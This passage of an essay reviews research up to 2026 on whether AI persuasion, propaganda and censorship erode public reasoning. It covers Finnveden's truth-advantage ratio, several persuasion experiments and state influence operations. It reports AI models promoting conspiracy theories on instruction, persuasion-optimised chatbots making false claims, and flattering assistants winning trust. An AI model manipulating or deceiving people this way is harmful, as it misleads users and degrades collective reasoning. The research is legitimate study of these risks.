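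Suppose one AI convinces 80% of listeners when it argues for something true and 30% when it argues for something false, while another convinces 90% either way. The second is more persuasive, but being convinced by it doesn't change the odds that its claim is true. Being convinced by the first raises those odds by a factor of about 2.7 (80 divided by 30). Developers can measure this difference in experiments on questions with known answers, whereas Kokotajlo's balance between tools and defences was much vaguer.

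To improve the ratio, Finnveden suggests that AIs should support their claims with arguments that people can check piece by piece. People could then distrust claims that lack such arguments without losing much. He also likes a proposal by another researcher, Tom Davidson, to train AIs to manipulate people in experiments, to find out which techniques work equally well for true and false conclusions, and to teach other AIs to point out those techniques.

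He concedes that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. Ethics and much of philosophy have no known answers to check against. He hopes that methods which work on questions with known answers will carry over to the rest, but nobody knows whether they will. Wei Dai worried about an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about right and wrong, a subject where the ratio can't be measured.

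Finnveden also worries about defences against AI persuasion. He thinks people will probably let AI assistants choose much of what they read, partly for protection from other people's AIs. Some will ask their assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, and may never be able to change their minds if one of those views is correct. Communities might press their members to use such filters. His suggestions for laws are more concrete than anything Kokotajlo had proposed. They could require AI-generated content paid for by a political campaign to cite sources for all its claims or take the same position with every user, and could stop organisations from paying a company to change what its chatbot tells people.

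Finnveden estimates how much public reasoning affects AI risk, which Kokotajlo did not. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have reasonable beliefs about the danger, he would more than halve his estimate of the probability of a takeover. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a decline in reasoning would be harmful, though it gives no further reason to expect a decline.

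Finnveden also suspects that bad reasoning sustains itself, because people who reason badly can't tell which methods are more reliable and so don't switch to them. *AI for epistemics: the good, the bad and the ugly*, a later LessWrong essay, likewise emphasises feedback loops. If these loops are strong enough, a society's reasoning could pass a point of no return before its control of AI does.

### Will people choose honest AI?

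William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is about what would happen if AI squeezed a century of technological progress into a decade, and it lists "epistemic disruption" among the challenges. It cites Barnes but not Kokotajlo, so it parallels his essay but does not build on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite her in their passage on super-persuasion, where they put spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars a year. Barnes had written "tens of billions", and said she had seen no estimate that seemed reliable.

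MacAskill and Moorhouse add a danger that could arise even if AI fails to persuade people. People who know that AI can argue well for anything may become stubborn and ignore good arguments along with bad ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* on how hard it already is to change people's minds. Even if people are as hard to fool as Mercier says, AI could still make them worse at reasoning together.

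MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve reasoning overall. It could check facts and arguments, make forecasts and give advice, and they assume that in a competitive market people will prefer honest and reliable models. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted all the dangers they list but thought they had badly underestimated the turmoil.

Barnes's argument about customer feedback supports the opposite conclusion, because customers who reward flattery will get assistants that flatter them. The market probably favours honesty where users can catch mistakes. But her imaginary assistant earns its users' trust this way, and would keep it whatever it told them about politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that users who trust an assistant on questions with clear answers could come to trust it on more controversial ones. They could, but they would just as easily come to trust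 an assistant that didn't deserve it.

Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, are less confident that things will go well by default. The thirty authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several researchers who run experiments on persuasion. They think AI could greatly improve how people reason, but only if someone makes it do so, and they describe three ways it could make people's reasoning worse.

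Persuasion and manipulation, Kokotajlo's subject, is one of the three mechanisms. The other two don't require anyone to be trying to persuade anybody. One is cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to AI and may get worse at it. The other is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. Yang and colleagues think this is already making ideas more alike and may eventually fragment them as well, which would combine the merging that Kokotajlo expected with the splintering in Clarke and Whittlestone's survey.

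The paper ends close to where Kokotajlo started. It warns that humanity's ability to deal with AI and other dangers may depend on how well its institutions can reason, and that it may be critical to act before their reasoning erodes. The resemblance is weak evidence that Kokotajlo influenced the paper, because anyone who thinks AI could damage public reasoning will soon notice that we need public reasoning to deal with AI.

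## Does the evidence up to 2026 bear the argument out?

Kokotajlo's argument depends on three claims being true. AI can persuade people, governments and campaigns use it for this, and societies reason worse as a result. By late 2026 there was strong evidence for the first claim and patchier evidence for the second. The third is much less clear, and Kokotajlo himself says he doesn't know whether it is true.

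### What did Kokotajlo expect by 2026?

The essay gives no dates, so nobody can directly judge it right or wrong. The world Kokotajlo described to Barnes, in which the cost of censorship falls a hundredfold, was an example, not a forecast.

He came closer to a forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story written nine months after the essay. He tried to make it as realistic as he could but expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. In the story, by 2024 Russia uses language models to produce cheap propaganda, and American campaigns train models on polls that show which content shifts opinion. Companies reward their chatbots for giving users "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. The Mormons set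 up a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system. The American government can hardly act because its politicians are products of this environment.

Much of the rest of the story held up well. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user's post, scored 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 totally correct, though the technical ones seemed to do better than the social ones. Propaganda was one of the misses. Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that the rise in AI-generated propaganda had "failed to materialize".

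Kokotajlo mostly agrees. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this" because AI propaganda had spread less than he feared (*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, 2026). In 2021 he thought technology companies were leaning left and using moderation to influence public debate. He expected them to automate this moderation and the political right to respond by building its own internet. Instead, many companies backed off or changed sides, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, which still has many left-wing users.

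Kokotajlo then hedged, saying he has "huge error bars" on how much AI propaganda has affected public debate and that the effect could be as large as he predicted or practically nothing. That uncertainty is fair for covert propaganda, which is designed to go unnoticed. But people would have noticed if the internet had split into four territories, and it did not. That split was the part of the story closest to the essay's "fewer, more powerful ideologies".

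### How well does AI persuade?

Kokotajlo doubted that chatbots would ever be the main persuasion tool, but most of the good experiments are about chatbots. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, all preregistered (the researchers published their plans before collecting the data). The experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

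Three of the experiments were about British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted people's ratings relative to the control group, in percentage points (pp), and how much further AI shifted them.

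| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the positions they expected to argue best, and were paid to do research. AI also reversed more people's views. Of those who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

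In the remaining experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but the AI increased the share of the bonus donated by 14.7 percentage points more than they did.

The AI won largely by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The AI persuaded people with many facts, or claims that looked like facts, and used nothing like Kokotajlo's elaborate ploy with the simulation argument.

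The coaching is a weak test of Kokotajlo's "coach", because the debaters got all their help beforehand, whereas his coach advises during the conversation. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then held their conversations without help, and could not paste in text. They improved by 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance.

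The slowed-down AI is probably a better guide to what a live coach could do, since someone typing out the coach's suggestions would be in much the same position. It did about as well as the coached debaters, who moved people 9.7 percentage points, twice as far as ordinary people did. A live coach might therefore help an amateur a lot and an expert hardly at all. It might work even better between friends, who trust each other more than strangers do, but these experiments tested only strangers.

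### Is there much room to improve?

Kokotajlo guessed that a system trained on people's reactions would discover much better ways to persuade them, while Karnofsky expected the gains to level off quickly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried something close to Kokotajlo's idea as part of a study of 76,977 people in Britain. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

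This training added 2.3 percentage points to the effect of open models, which anyone can download, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of models that leading companies had already refined. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added about as much as the training did for open models. Prompts based on subtler techniques, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. So far these results seem closer to Karnofsky's guess than Kokotajlo's, although a system that learned from people's behaviour over months might find ways to persuade them that one conversation can't reveal.

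The same experiments weaken Kokotajlo's case that large ideologies will pull ahead because they have more money and data. Training raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching a much larger commercial model, and even a poor movement could afford that. Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added only 0.4 points on average. But that information was at most a few demographic and political facts, the person's starting opinion and a short explanation of it. Kokotajlo was thinking of years of chat logs and emails, which might help more.

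### Do the effects last?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The team that had tested AI against experts contacted its participants again in September 2026, in a follow-up that was not preregistered. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had become undetectable after about four and a half months.

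A measurable effect ten months after a 15-minute chat is impressive, and two points could matter in a close election, but the effect is far from a conversion. A movement that wanted to keep the full effect would have to keep talking to people, which is why Barnes worried about companions and assistants that people use every day. These experiments don't show whether the effects of daily conversations would add up over the years or level off after the first few.

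### Does the truth have an advantage?

If every side has equally good AI, perhaps the side that is right will win, because it has better evidence. Some experiments with conspiracy theories are encouraging. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues recruited Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, participants talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with people who discussed something else, and by nearly as much compared with people who read a list of the known facts.

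This is a hard case for AI because little was known about the Trump gunman, so the chatbot had few facts to offer and relied more on urging people to wait for evidence. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the chatbot were less likely to think the truth would be hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, talking to the chatbot had no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

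But chatbots can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments with nearly 4,000 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards had been removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory.

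The experiments with debaters and canvassers support the same conclusion. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly any more likely to think they had been lied to. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. A tool trained only to persuade may therefore come to make false claims even if nobody asks it to lie.

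So truth has no natural advantage here, but developers can give it one. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. That single instruction produced much of the asymmetry Finnveden wanted. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them instead, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly promoted them when instructed to.

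Two other results were hopeful. Correcting the AI's false claims straight afterwards more than reversed their effect. Participants also became much less willing to post in support of a theory after the AI had argued against it, but only slightly more willing after it had argued for it. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. However, the posts were imaginary, and a propagandist is unlikely to correct false claims straight after making them.

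*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn which AI to trust, using questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed a reliable assistant 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time. They had just five conversations, so longer experience might help. But in politics the right answer often becomes clear years later or never, which makes it less likely that people will recognize honest assistants and choose them.

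### Who is using it?

The clearest cases come from state propaganda. Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation, spreads invented or distorted news through a network of imitation news sites. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) presents evidence that AI wrote some of its articles. The evidence includes prompts left in the text by mistake. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video that exaggerated Iran's military strength during its conflict with the United States and Israel.

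Producing propaganda with AI no longer takes much money or skill. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, showed that small models on ordinary computers can produce consistent political messages in the voices of invented people, with no human involved. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports of political campaigns and covert operations using AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public.

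None of this shows that the propaganda works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the use of AI to influence people in the real world is "documented but not yet widespread", and there is little systematic evidence that it works better than human-made material. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people widely shared the material. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. The true share may be higher, since AI-written text is easy to miss, but the figure does not point to AI propaganda on the scale Kokotajlo's story describes.

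Companies don't seem to be training chatbots to change people's politics either. Kokotajlo told Collier that he doesn't think they are, partly because no whistleblower has come forward and partly because changes in a user's views are hard to measure. He had heard from someone at OpenAI that its product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell subscriptions. If so, Karnofsky was right to expect companies to keep optimising for engagement.

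Censorship is harder to judge. In his reply to Barnes, Kokotajlo asked for research tracking the cost of censorship over time. None of these studies does that, so the hundredfold fall in his example remains unchecked. This gap is serious because the modest, fading effects of persuasion are no reason to worry less about censorship.

### Has public reasoning got worse?

Even if AI persuasion were common, societies would not necessarily reason worse. Campaigns on opposite sides might cancel each other out, and some people would be better informed. Researchers also pay participants in the experiments to have a long political conversation, which few people would do unpaid with a stranger's chatbot. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from the other side and have more to lose by changing their minds.

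Clarke's version of the argument, about stickier ideologies, is probably the strongest, but these experiments test it least. They measure whether AI can move people towards a position, and Costello and colleagues deliberately chose undecided people. To test stickiness, researchers would have to give committed believers an AI that agrees with them, then see whether the believers become harder to persuade or less likely to leave the ideology. Costello's team mentions entrenching believers as a subject for future work.

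These studies also don't follow a whole society over time. If polarisation rose, it would be hard to attribute the rise to AI in particular, because American politics was already badly polarised before ChatGPT. One way to test whether AI contributed would be to compare similar groups of people who got access to it at different times.

AI could also distort public debate without persuading anyone. Kokotajlo admitted to Collier that he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows that bots could be writing them. People who do this may misjudge what others believe even if their own views don't change. He suspects that the people who could measure the effect are the ones running the bots, and they don't publish papers. Collier thought the platforms probably have data too, but Twitter isn't sharing it.
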